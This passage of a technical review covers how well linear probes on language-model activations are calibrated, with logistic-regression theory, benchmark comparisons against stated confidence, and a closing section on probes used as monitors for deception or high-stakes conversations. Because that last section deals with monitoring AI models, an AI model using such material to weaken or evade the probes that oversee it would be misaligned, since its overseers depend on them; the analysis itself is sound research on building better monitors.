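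On new data, this can make the loss rise while the classifications improve. Soudry and colleagues observed this in an image classifier trained without a penalty. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because it grew more confident in its remaining mistakes. They advise using the error instead of the loss to decide when to stop training. This works for a probe that only needs to give yes-or-no answers, but it can leave the probe's probabilities overconfident.

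(The optimiser can affect the direction as well. In one of their two-dimensional examples, the popular optimiser Adam separated the classes perfectly but settled on a different direction from gradient descent.)

Having more examples than activations does not guarantee a finite solution. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) describes the boundary for normally distributed inputs. If $d/n$ is above 1/2, the data are almost certainly separable even when the labels are pure noise. Labels that depend on the inputs make the classes easier to separate, so a finite solution requires still more examples. A probe on 4,096 activations therefore needs at least 8,192 examples.

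*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with labels so noisy that even the true weights misclassify 35% of cases. In that example, the fitted weights grow without limit when there are fewer than about 2.4 examples per dimension, or roughly 9,800 examples for 4,096 activations. As the weights grow, nearly every input gets a probability close to 0 or 1. The few inputs still at 0.75 lie almost exactly on the boundary between the classes, where positives and negatives are equally common. By the paper's formula, the true frequency at any stated probability strictly between 0 and 1 therefore tends to 0.5.

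### Overconfidence with plenty of data

More data makes the solution finite, but it does not remove the overconfidence. Bai and colleagues proved this in a setting that is about as favourable to logistic regression as possible. The activations are independent and normally distributed. The true probability is exactly $\sigma(w_\star \cdot h)$ for some true weight vector $w_\star$, so the probe has the right form and only has to estimate the weights. There is no penalty. They let $n$ and $d$ grow together, keeping $d/n$ at a fixed small value, and showed that for every stated probability $p$ between 0.5 and 1, the true frequency is lower than $p$ by approximately

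$$C_p \cdot \frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0 .$$

Below 0.5, the true frequency is instead higher than the predicted probability. Doubling the number of examples roughly halves the error, but the probe remains overconfident. Textbook theory, which keeps $d$ fixed while $n$ grows, by contrast predicts that a probe is about equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident. That theory applies when $d/n$ is practically zero, and few probes come close to that.

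Their simulation with $n = 2{,}000$ and $d = 100$ had twenty examples per dimension, and the fitted classifier was still overconfident at all confidence levels. When they kept $d$ at 100 and varied $d/n$ from 0.01 to 0.25, the overconfidence grew with the ratio. The theoretical curves were almost identical to the simulated ones, even though the theorem strictly applies only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions.

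### Length and angle

The proof relies on a closed formula for the calibration error at a stated probability $p$:

$$\Delta_p = p - \mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w_\star\rVert}{\lVert \hat w\rVert}\cos\theta \cdot \log\frac{p}{1-p} \;+\; \lVert w_\star\rVert \sin\theta \cdot Z\right)\right].$$

$\hat w$ is now the fitted weight vector, $\theta$ is the angle between it and the true weight vector $w_\star$, and $\mathbb{E}_Z$ is the average over a standard normal variable $Z$. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the true score of an input to which the probe gives probability $p$. The part before the plus sign is the best estimate of that score from the probe's output. The part with $Z$ comes from the component of $w_\star$ perpendicular to $\hat w$. The probe's output doesn't depend on the input along that direction, so this part varies from input to input like noise.

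The probe can go wrong in two ways. If its weights are too long, the ratio of lengths is below 1 and the true score is closer to zero than the probe's score. If its direction is off by an angle, the cosine of that angle also moves the true score towards zero, and the noise lowers the average probability further. This happens because $\sigma$ flattens out as it approaches 1, so a true score somewhat above the best guess raises the probability less than one equally far below lowers it.

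Take a true weight vector of length 2, a fitted one with a cosine of 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees), and a stated probability of 0.9, whose log-odds are 2.197. If the fitted length is also 2, the true score is $0.8 \times 2.197 = 1.758$ plus noise with standard deviation $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$, and averaging $\sigma$ over the noise gives a true frequency of 0.801. If the fitted length is 4, the 1.758 falls to 0.879 and the true frequency to 0.665. These figures are arithmetic from the formula, not measurements, and so are the other two in this table of what a stated 0.90 really means:

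| Length of fitted weights | Perfect direction | Cosine 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 4 (doubled) | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Even when the weights have exactly the right length, the wrong direction alone makes the probe overconfident by ten percentage points. For the stated 0.9 to be accurate, the fitted weights would have to be shortened to about 1.3, well below the true length. A probe with a poor direction captures less information about the label, so its probabilities have to be less extreme.

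The noise term lowers the average only where the curve flattens out. Bai and colleagues show that any symmetric S-shaped curve that flattens steadily above its midpoint leads to overconfidence in the same way. They also construct a curve that leads to underconfidence, but in their simulation this happens only for stated probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51, so the exception doesn't matter in practice.

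Sur and Candès fitted an unpenalised logistic regression with 4,000 examples and 800 dimensions, and found that the estimated weights were scattered around 1.499 times the true ones. A probe fits chance patterns in its training data as well as real ones, so it separates the training examples better than the true weights would, and better separation leads logistic regression to longer weights. The theory also gives the size of the scatter, which turns the fitted direction away from the true one. In the table below, only the inflation figures are from Sur and Candès, and the last three columns are calculated from their values.

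| Examples per dimension | Inflation of the weights | Length relative to true length | Cosine with true direction | True frequency at a stated 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.26 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.77 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Both rows assume true log-odds with a variance of 5, so about 95% of true probabilities lie between 0.011 and 0.989. A common rule of thumb for safe logistic regression is ten examples per variable. A probe with 4,096 activations would need about 41,000 labelled questions to satisfy this rule, and even then, a predicted probability of 0.90 would correspond to a true probability of 0.81.

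### What recalibration repairs

Platt scaling multiplies a probe's score by a slope, which has the same effect as changing the length of the weight vector. Recalibration can therefore correct the vector's length but not its direction.

Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, derive the ideal correction to a fitted probe's score when the inputs are normally distributed. The correction rescales the score according to the angle between the fitted and true directions and averages over the noise, as in the formula above. They prove that the result is calibrated and that no other function of the score comes closer to the true probabilities. The larger the angle, the more noise the correction has to add. If the fitted direction is perpendicular to the true one, the correction assigns every input the base rate. Platt scaling converges to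 this correction as the recalibration set grows, provided that the true curve is a cumulative normal, which the logistic curve closely resembles.

In the worked example, their formula gives a slope of about 0.64 for the probe of length 2 and about 0.32 for the probe of length 4. The slope depends on both the probe's direction and the length of its weights, so a slope of 0.43, like the one in the earlier table of 1,000 questions, could come from a good direction with very long weights or from a poor direction with moderately long ones. Nobody can tell which from the slope alone, but comparing two probes fitted on separate samples gives some idea of the angle.

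Shortening the weights to 1.3 makes the example probe calibrated to within about one percentage point at every level, although its cosine with the true direction is still 0.8. Of the inputs that it now gives a probability of 0.9, about 90% are positive, but their individual true probabilities vary widely, with 95% of them between 0.59 and 0.99 by the same arithmetic. Clarté and colleagues also note that calibration is only an average. In their model, true probabilities at a given stated probability are much more spread out than the calibration error suggests.

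The effects of the weights' length and angle separate even more clearly if positives and negatives form two normally distributed clusters of equal size with the same covariance. Linear discriminant analysis then gives the best weights. For this model, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split a classifier's expected loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration. They prove that rescaling the weights can always remove the calibration error without changing the refinement error. For a given problem, refinement error depends only on the angle between the learned weights and the best weights.

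With the same numbers as before (a true length of 2 and a cosine of 0.8, both measured relative to the spread within each cluster), the calibrated length in this model is $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$. Even with the best recalibration, the probe's AUROC is 0.87, compared with 0.92 for the true direction, and it misclassifies 21% of cases instead of 16%.

A well-calibrated probe may therefore have a badly estimated direction. Low calibration error is not evidence that the weight vector can be interpreted, especially when the low error comes from recalibration.

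### What the L2 penalty does

Researchers almost always use a penalty when fitting a probe with thousands of activations. An L2 penalty keeps the solution finite even on separable data, and it counteracts overconfidence by shortening the weight vector. Bai and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover penalised regression, but they expect a penalty to reduce calibration error in their model as long as it doesn't turn the weight vector too far from the true direction.

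Clarté and colleagues extended the theory to penalised regression and found that overconfidence turns into underconfidence as the penalty grows. In the worked example, if a penalty shortened the weights from 1.3 to 0.65 without changing their direction, predictions made with 0.75 confidence would be correct 90% of the time. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) found the same trade-off in a simulation with one-dimensional inputs, using a measure of calibration error that needs no bins. The error was lowest at an intermediate penalty, with smaller penalties overfitting and larger ones underfitting.

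The penalty changes the direction as well as the length. When it is very strong, every probability is close to 0.5, and setting the slope of the penalised loss to zero gives, for classes of equal size,

$$w \approx \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{8\alpha} ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. This is the class-mean difference, shrunk almost to nothing. The probe is then extremely underconfident, but its ranking may be good or bad depending on the data. A strong penalty would do real harm in the two-unit network from the first section, where the class-mean difference ranked cases much worse than linear discriminant analysis. With thousands of activations and few examples it may help, because the class-mean difference avoids having to correct for a covariance that the data are too few to pin down.

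The penalty controls both the length and the angle of the weight vector, and there is no reason to expect one value to be best for both. Accuracy depends only on the vector's direction and the intercept, and AUROC only on the direction, so neither can be used to choose the length. Clarté and colleagues compared the penalty that minimises the error rate on validation data with the one that minimises the logistic loss. The two gave nearly the same test error, but in most settings the penalty chosen by loss left the classifier much less overconfident. With many examples and noisy labels, however, it left the classifier more overconfident, and with few examples it produced mild underconfidence.

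In another of their settings, with ten examples per dimension and almost no penalty, the classifier misclassified 17.4% of cases, compared with 17.3% for the best possible method, which averages over all plausible weight vectors and is calibrated by construction. Despite its nearly optimal error rate, the classifier was clearly overconfident. Tuning a probe's penalty by accuracy or AUROC therefore does little to ensure that the probe is well calibrated.

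The loss is a better guide, but minimising it is a compromise between two kinds of error. *Rethinking Early Stopping* analyses penalised logistic regression with two examples per dimension and a best possible error rate of 10%. Calibration error and refinement error are lowest at different penalties, and the total loss is lowest somewhere between them. Which of the two needs the stronger penalty depends on whether many directions carry information about the label or only a few.

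Since recalibration can correct the length afterwards, the paper recommends choosing the penalty that minimizes refinement error alone. To do this, one fits a probe with each candidate penalty, applies temperature scaling on validation data, and measures the remaining loss. One then keeps the penalty with the lowest loss and recalibrates that probe. In the example, this would lower the final loss by 2%, and in other settings of the same model by up to 25%.

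In tests on real data with neural networks and decision-tree models, the researchers used the same criterion to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. This helped on most tabular datasets with at least 10,000 samples, but the results were noisier on smaller ones. A probe developer with a few hundred validation labels may well see no gain from the choice of penalty, but will still need to recalibrate.

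### How far the assumptions hold for real activations

The formula for $\Delta_p$ uses only the true score and the probe's score of each input, so it is enough for these two scores to be jointly normal. The activations themselves need not be independent or normally distributed, which would be an implausible assumption for a language model. Both scores are weighted sums of thousands of activations, and such sums tend to be close to normal even when the activations are not. Li and Sur account for correlated activations by weighting lengths and angles by the activations' covariance, so the relevant cosine is the correlation between the two scores, not the plain cosine between the weight vectors.

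Checks on inputs that aren't normally distributed are mostly encouraging. Sur and Candès repeated their simulation with features that take only the values 0, 1 and 2, like genetic variants, and found that the theory's inflation factor of 1.499 still fitted. Bai and colleagues classified 25,000 photographs into five classes directly from 3,072 pixel values. Their classifier was overconfident on the real labels, and more so on labels they simulated from a logistic model. But the theoretical arguments for going beyond normal inputs require extreme values to be rare. If a few units in a layer have enormous activations on some tokens, these arguments may fail, so it is worth plotting a probe's scores before relying on it.

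Li and Sur ran the closest test to an actual probe. They fitted linear classifiers to the frozen outputs of three pretrained networks (one each for images, text and molecules), using 300 to 800 training examples and 384 to 768 dimensions. The uncorrected classifiers had an ECE of 0.12 to 0.14. Correcting for the angle lowered it to between 0.013 and 0.025. Platt scaling reached 0.018 to 0.068 with 500 additional labelled examples and 0.024 to 0.093 with 100.

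The test used labels simulated from a logistic model with an offset, but the fitted classifier had no intercept to match it, so length and angle may not explain all of the initial error. The correction also used the true angle, which is unknown in practice, because the method for estimating it was unstable on these data. The test is good evidence that real activations are close enough to normal for the formula to work, but because the labels were simulated, it is not evidence that real labels follow a logistic model.

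That assumption about the labels is probably the weakest. If a language model's chance of answering correctly depends on its activations in some curved way, there is no true weight vector, and even the best linear probe may be miscalibrated in ways that $d/n$ does not predict and more data will not fix. Clarté and colleagues studied a very mild mismatch, in which the labels followed a cumulative normal curve instead of the almost identical logistic one. The calibration error at a stated confidence of 0.75 then levelled off at about 0.0011 instead of shrinking to zero. That error is negligible, but a real mismatch could be far worse.

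The right values of $n$ and $d$ are also unclear. If the dataset has several labelled answers per question, the effective $n$ may be much smaller than the number of labels. Unpenalised logistic regression gives the same predictions after any invertible linear transformation of the activations, so a direction in which the activations barely vary counts as much as any other. Its $d$ is therefore 4,096 even if a hundred directions contain nearly all the variation. With an L2 penalty, the effective number of dimensions may be far below 4,096, because the penalty discourages the large weights a probe needs to use low-variance directions. The prediction of overconfidence is fairly safe for an unpenalised probe, but with a penalty, even the sign of the error depends on the penalty's strength and has to be measured on held-out answers.

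## Calibration measured on held-out answers

A probe that predicts whether a language model's answer is correct usually has a lower calibration error than the model's stated confidence, the number the model writes when asked how sure it is. Most of the evidence comes from questions similar to the probe's training questions. When the questions get easier or harder, the probe's probabilities often change less than the model's accuracy does. For some models, stated confidence has a lower calibration error than a probe.

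### Probes against stated confidence

Radharapu and colleagues tested their probes on eight judges, language models that each read a question and two responses, write out their reasoning and pick the better response. The probe reads the activation at the last token. It is a linear regression whose output the researchers clip to the range from 0 to 1. They trained it on 4,000 verdicts from a dataset called PPE, half of them about which response is correct and half about which response people preferred. Then they tested it on other PPE verdicts and on two new benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench. The results for the Llama 70B judge were:

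| Test set | Judge's accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.65 | 0.131 | 0.025 |
| PPE, preference | 0.66 | 0.121 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench | 0.64 | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.89 | 0.045 | 0.067 |

On the correctness part of PPE, the probe had the lowest ECE for seven of the eight judges. For the eighth, GPT-OSS 20B, the agreement among ten sampled verdicts had an ECE of 0.098, compared with 0.119 for the probe. Sampling ten verdicts takes about ten times as much computing, so a probe with a slightly higher ECE would still be useful.

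On JudgeBench, though, the probes could hardly tell right verdicts from wrong ones for the Llama judges (the reported AUROCs run from 0.52 to 0.63). For these judges, always predicting the judge's average accuracy on PPE would have been better calibrated than using the probe. For Llama 70B, this constant prediction would have an ECE of about 0.01, against 0.077 for the probe. For the two Qwen judges, whose probes had AUROCs of about 0.7, the probes were slightly better calibrated than the constant, with an ECE of 0.059 against 0.07 in one case. The paper doesn't include a constant baseline, so the constant's ECEs were calculated here from the accuracies it reports.

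Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe with the stated confidence of a forecasting model, which usually gets a few retrieved news articles with each question. On 302 test questions with ten forecasts each, the two ranked answers about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 but too high above it. Forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were right 44% of the time.

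The ECE of 0.044 is a rough estimate. The researchers trained probes at 36 layers, with three kinds of pooling and at seven points in the model's reasoning. They scored all 756 combinations on the same 302 questions and picked the best, so some of its advantage is luck. The number of questions is also small. A perfectly calibrated probe would show an ECE of about 0.02 on 3,020 independent forecasts, and about 0.07 if the ten forecasts for each question were always right or wrong together. The ECE expected by chance here lies between those values, so 0.044 is compatible with perfect calibration, and 0.06 on new questions would not be surprising.

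The researchers repeated the experiment on two other models and avoided the selection problem by choosing layers on separate validation questions. They trained the probes on 11,835 forecasts and tested them on 2,960. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a mean-pooling probe had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.287 for the model's stated confidence. For GLM-4.5-Air, an attention probe had an ECE of 0.102, compared with 0.255. These gaps are too large to be explained by chance, but they are large partly because both models' stated confidence is so poorly calibrated.

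### Predicting a share instead of a single answer

A language model that samples its answers may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore asked how well a probe predicts the share of attempts that succeed. They estimated this share, $\mu$, from 100 answers per question. If a probe gives the question a probability $s$, its expected squared error against a single answer is

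$$(s-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu) .$$

Their measure includes only the left-hand term. For a question the model gets right 60% of the time, a probe that outputs 0.6 has zero error on this measure but an expected Brier score of 0.24 when scored against single answers.

They call this capability calibration, which is stricter than ordinary calibration. A constant prediction equal to the overall accuracy is calibrated in the ordinary sense, but it is wrong for every question whose share of correct answers differs from that accuracy.

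Knowing the share is useful when someone plans to sample many answers. For Olmo 3 7B on mathematics, a probe predicted the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, and its mean squared error was 0.015. Predicting the same chance from the known outcome of one attempt gave an error of 0.080.

The comparison between probes and stated confidence covered three models and seven datasets. To make it fair, stated confidence was also recalibrated with isotonic regression on the probe's training questions. The probe had the lowest error on all seven datasets for Olmo 3 7B, five for Qwen3-8B, and none for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, recalibrated stated confidence had lower error than the probe on six datasets and tied with it on the seventh, where unadjusted stated confidence had the lowest error.

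The likely reason is that gpt-oss-20b reasons before it states its confidence, using roughly as much compute as answering the question, while the probe reads activations from before the first word. The model may have half solved the problem by the time it gives a number. Stated confidence from such a model is a serious alternative to the probe, whose main advantage is then that it takes less compute than generating one token.

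Yang and colleagues also use a random number between 0 and 1 as their baseline, which is easy to beat. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, Qwen3-8B is right only 3.1% of the time. Predicting 0.031 for every question would give an error of at most 0.0300, slightly lower than the probe's error of 0.0306.

### Easier and harder questions

RewardBench, the one benchmark where the Llama 70B judge's probe was less well calibrated than the judge's stated confidence, is much easier than PPE for most judges. Llama 70B is right on about 66% of PPE verdicts and 89% of RewardBench verdicts. ECE is always at least the gap between a probe's average probability and the overall accuracy, so this probe's ECE of 0.067 on RewardBench means that its average probability there was at least 0.82, high enough to reflect most of the rise in accuracy from PPE.

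Other probes' probabilities rose much less with accuracy. J1 Llama 8B, a model fine-tuned for judging, was right 60% of the time on PPE and 84% on RewardBench, where its probe had an ECE of 0.190. The researchers describe the probes as underconfident on RewardBench, which would put this probe's average probability there at about 0.65, some five points higher than on PPE. A probe that can hardly tell right verdicts from wrong ones can be calibrated on PPE only by keeping its probabilities near the PPE average, so it has little basis for raising them when all the verdicts become more reliable.

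The J1 judge's stated confidence averaged close to 0.8 on both RewardBench and the correctness part of PPE. Its ECE was 0.007 on RewardBench, where its 84% accuracy happened to match that confidence, and 0.213 on PPE. Radharapu and colleagues argue that a cautious probe is preferable in medicine or law, where trusting a wrong verdict can do serious harm. That may be so, but someone who wants caution can get it by raising the threshold on a calibrated probe, and a few hundred labelled RewardBench verdicts would probably be enough to correct most of the probe's calibration error.

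The forecasting probe was also less well calibrated on new sources, but it remained better calibrated than stated confidence. Its ECE was 0.064 on sports questions, compared with 0.089 for stated confidence, and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, compared with 0.178.

In mathematics, the probe that ranked answers best was not always the best calibrated. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on 3,999 questions from MATH, a standard dataset, and tested them on 145 competition problems with four answers each. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe ranked answers better than the alternatives (AUROC of 0.894 against 0.752) and was better calibrated (ECE of 0.083 against 0.270). They then tested a version of the model whose further training had also improved its stated confidence. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for a score based on token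 probabilities, but it was less well calibrated than stated confidence (ECE of 0.143 against 0.125).

That last difference is weak evidence about calibration, because the researchers recalibrated stated confidence with isotonic regression but did not recalibrate the probe. The paper also prints the difference as 0.040 instead of 0.018, without explaining why. With 145 questions and 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe with mid-range probabilities would have an ECE somewhere between 0.06 and 0.13. The test is evidence that the probe's ranking carried over to harder problems, but it doesn't show whether its probabilities remained calibrated.

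The largest failures occur when a probe is trained on one dataset and tested on another with a very different success rate. The table gives four examples for gpt-oss-20b from Yang and colleagues. The last column, calculated from their accuracies, shows the error from always predicting the training dataset's success rate. This error is a range because the spread of difficulty within each test set is not known exactly.

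| Trained on (share correct) | Tested on (share correct) | Error of probe | Error of constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (65%) | SimpleQA (4%) | 0.089 | 0.37–0.41 |
| TriviaQA (65%) | MATH (96%) | 0.028 | 0.09–0.14 |
| GSM8K (96%) | SimpleQA (4%) | 0.863 | 0.84–0.88 |
| SimpleQA (4%) | GSM8K (96%) | 0.853 | 0.84–0.88 |

The probe trained on trivia correctly predicted that SimpleQA would be much harder and MATH much easier, even though MATH is a different kind of task. The probes trained on GSM8K (grade-school maths) and on SimpleQA did no better than always predicting the success rate in their training data. This is plausibly because nearly every question in those training sets has the same outcome, which leaves too few examples of the other outcome to learn from. The pattern is weaker for the other two models, whose probes trained on lopsided sets still adjusted their predictions somewhat.

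Training a probe on a mixture of datasets can reduce its error on other datasets. For Olmo 3 7B, a probe trained only on GSM8K had an error of 0.604 on SimpleQA, while one trained on both GSM8K and TriviaQA had an error of 0.040. The mixture barely increased error on the two training datasets. It did not reliably reduce error on general exams, which resemble neither dataset.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found a similar limit with five open models and nine datasets of factual, logical and mathematical questions. With 500 training examples, ordinary probes had an average ECE of about 0.23 on their own dataset and 0.31 on another dataset of the same kind. Probes transferred less well, and inconsistently, between different kinds of question, such as from factual recall to mathematics.

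### Pooling and hidden layers

In the sweep over 756 probes, attention and covariance probes both ranked forecasts well, but attention probes were persistently overconfident and covariance probes were much better calibrated. Sarfati and colleagues don't explain this gap in calibration. Because the two kinds discriminate equally well, a temperature fitted on separate questions might remove most of the gap, so it matters mainly to people who want to use a probe's raw output. The gap also may not be general, since on GLM-4.5-Air the lowest ECE they report for any probe was 0.097, from a linear probe, hardly better than the attention probe's 0.102.

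The evidence on multilayer probes conflicts more sharply. Kale trained linear and multilayer probes on 600 examples from each domain and tested them on 400, reducing the activations to 128 dimensions first. The ECEs, averaged over five models, were:

| Probe, reading activations after the answer | Factual | Logic | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| One hidden layer | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
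| Two hidden layers | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.478 |

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, mention in one sentence that probes with two layers performed no differently from linear ones. They give no figures.

Their use of squared error instead of ECE cannot explain why the two results differ. Squared error is never smaller than the square of the ECE, so an ECE of 0.48 implies a squared error of at least 0.23. Their linear probes had errors between 0.02 and 0.05 on the two larger maths datasets, so the difference would have been obvious if their two-layer probes had been as badly calibrated as Kale's.

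Sample size is a better explanation. Yang and colleagues trained on 7,473 grade-school problems and 12,000 from MATH, over ten times as many as Kale used. But sample size may be only part of the explanation, because their smallest training set had only 348 questions and their remark about two-layer probes isn't limited to any one dataset.

The set-ups differ in two other ways that probably matter. Yang and colleagues used validation questions to tune the learning rate, the number of training epochs and the penalty, while Kale describes no such tuning. Yang and colleagues also used shares as labels instead of single outcomes, which limits how overconfident a probe can become by memorising. A flexible probe that memorises a share of 0.63 stops at a probability of 0.63 instead of moving towards 1, as it would with a label of 1.

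An ECE near 0.48 also suggests that training went badly wrong. If a probe gives only probabilities of 0 and 1, its ECE equals its error rate, so 0.48 would mean it was wrong on nearly half of the questions. Kale concludes that information about correctness is mostly linear in the activations and that extra capacity only adds overfitting. The table is decent evidence of overfitting at this sample size, but weak evidence that the information is mostly linear, because a multilayer probe with early stopping or recalibration might have done as well as the linear one.

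(Logistic regression was hardly well calibrated either. With 600 examples and 128 dimensions, it had fewer than five examples per dimension, a ratio at which theory predicts serious overconfidence without a penalty.)

### Loss functions and softer labels

Radharapu and colleagues found large differences in calibration between probes trained on the Brier score and probes trained on the log loss. For Llama 70B, training on the Brier score gave an ECE of 0.037 on the correctness part of PPE, and training on the log loss gave 0.150. On RewardBench, the Brier score gave 0.120 and the log loss gave 0.065. Across three judges, the log loss was better on RewardBench every time and worse in five of six comparisons on PPE. Both losses are lowest on average when the stated probability equals the true frequency, so the choice between them shouldn't matter much with enough data and a probe of the right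 form.

That is what one would expect if the probes trained on log loss gave higher probabilities everywhere, which could be an artefact of clipping. According to the training details, the researchers clipped the probe's raw output to the range from 0 to 1. For a probe trained on log loss, the raw output is normally the log-odds, so clipping it would turn every probability above 0.73 into certainty. The paper doesn't say whether they handled these probes differently. The Brier-trained probe also has an ECE of 0.120 on RewardBench in this comparison but 0.067 for the same judge in the main results, so the figures vary between runs by about as much as they differ between losses.

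Other results don't suggest that the Brier score has an advantage over the log loss. Yang and colleagues compared the two on validation questions and chose the log loss for all three models. The covariance probe with an ECE of 0.044 also used the log loss, without any recalibration. Its developers kept the version with the lowest validation loss, which keeps the weights from growing past the point where growth helps. How the length of the weights is limited probably matters more than which of the two losses is used.

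Changing the labels is a more interesting option. Kale first trained a probe on activations from after the model had answered, when more is known about whether the answer is right. He then trained a second probe on activations from before the answer, and gave it the first probe's probabilities as labels in place of the correct-or-incorrect outcomes. On factual questions, the results were:

| Probe | ECE | AUROC |
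|---|---|---|
| Before the answer, trained on outcomes | 0.161 | 0.696 |
| Before the answer, trained on the later probe's probabilities | 0.133 | 0.731 |
| After the answer, trained on outcomes | 0.104 | 0.756 |

The method in the second row takes no more compute to run than the one in the first, since neither needs the model to answer. The gain in AUROC is informative because recalibration could not have produced it. An outcome is a noisy version of the probability behind it, and the later probe's output presumably removes some of the noise. Sampling 100 answers per question reduces the noise more directly but takes much more compute. The gain was smaller on mathematics, where AUROC rose from 0.634 to 0.652.

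Kale's method of choosing layers makes his calibration figures noisier than necessary. For each model and dataset, he selected the layer with the lowest ECE on a tenth of the training questions, or about 108 of them. With ten bins and that few questions, even a perfectly calibrated probe would often show an ECE of about 0.12, so differences between layers are largely noise. Log loss would have been a safer criterion for choosing the layer.

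### What the labels and the text leave open

All these figures measure agreement with a grader. Sarfati and colleagues had another language model decide whether a forecast matched the actual outcome, and Kale counted a factual answer as right only if it matched an accepted answer after normalisation. Suppose a grader's only error is to reject one in ten right answers at random. Answers that are right 90% of the time then get a positive label 81% of the time. A probe trained on these labels learns to give 0.81, and its ECE is zero on test answers labelled by the same grader. More held-out data labelled this way would not expose the error, but grading a few hundred answers by hand might. The preference half of PPE has no right verdict in this sense, so a probability of 0.7 there means that 70% of such verdicts agree with the recorded preference.

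Kale also sampled each dataset so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of it. This keeps the test from being trivial, but the resulting probabilities don't apply to a model that correctly answers 95% of the questions it gets in real use.

The text that produced the activations may also leak the answer. GLM-4.7-Flash often drafts its forecast in the middle of its reasoning, before the official answer, which the researchers cut off. They therefore repeated the comparison on 423 forecasts that had no draft and a usable stated confidence. The probe's lead in AUROC over stated confidence was then 0.055, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.111, so there may be no real difference. For GLM-4.5-Air, they removed forecasts in which a stated probability appeared early, and the lead was still 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149). These checks cover only ranking, and nobody has shown that the probe's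 advantage in ECE is the same without the leaks.

The forecasting model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the retrieved articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time otherwise. A probe could therefore predict correctness fairly well by detecting whether the articles seem to answer the question. Probes that read only the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76, as high as the chosen probe reached after the model had finished reasoning. So most of what the chosen probe picks up concerns the question and its articles, and its calibration may well depend on the quality of the retrieval.

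For the judges, the researchers prompt the model to put any doubts into words and have the probe read the activation that follows, so that the probe has access to the hedging. But a classifier that read only the judge's written reasoning could use the same phrases, and on trivia questions a text-only classifier beat the correctness probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. A low ECE is good evidence that a probe's probabilities are usable on similar cases, but the probe would have to beat a classifier trained on the text to support the claim that the activations contain information about correctness that the text does not.

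## Probes used as monitors: rare positives, thresholds and new conditions

A monitor usually runs on cases unlike those it was trained and tested on. A correctness probe gets fairly similar numbers of right and wrong answers, but a probe that detects deception or cyberattack requests may get one positive in a hundred cases, or in ten thousand. Its developers typically train it on data with a much higher proportion of positives and test it on only a few dozen positives. They then turn its probability into an alarm that goes off above some threshold.

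### Correcting for the base rate

Let $\pi$ be the share of positives in the data on which a probe is calibrated. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case with score $s$ is positive are

$$\frac{\Pr(Y=1\mid s)}{\Pr(Y=0\mid s)} = \frac{f(s\mid Y=1)}{f(s\mid Y=0)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} .$$

The factor with $f$, the likelihood ratio, compares how often positives and negatives get this score. If positives become rarer but otherwise look the same as before, the likelihood ratio stays the same and only the base rate changes, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. An old probability $p$ therefore becomes a new probability $p'$ with

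$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)} .$$

For a probe trained on balanced data, $\pi$ is 0.5 and the denominator is 1. A probability of 0.90 means odds of 9. If 1% of cases are positive when the probe is in use, the correction multiplies those odds by 1/99, giving odds of 0.091 and a probability of 0.083.

| Probability from balanced data | 10% positive in use | 1% positive | 0.1% positive |
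|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

For a logistic-regression probe, the correction subtracts a constant from the score (about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99, when positives fall from half to 1%). The AUROC stays the same, and so do the shares of positives and negatives above any given score, but the share of alarms that are real can fall sharply.

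McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. Although the training data were synthetic and the test data came from other sources, the probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best monitor built from a full language model. Half the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, so about 98% of the probe's alarms there would be correct. At the same detection and false-positive rates, 30% of alarms would be correct if 1% of conversations were high-stakes, and 4% if 0.1% were. The true percentages may well be lower, because the researchers removed ambiguous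 conversations from the test sets.

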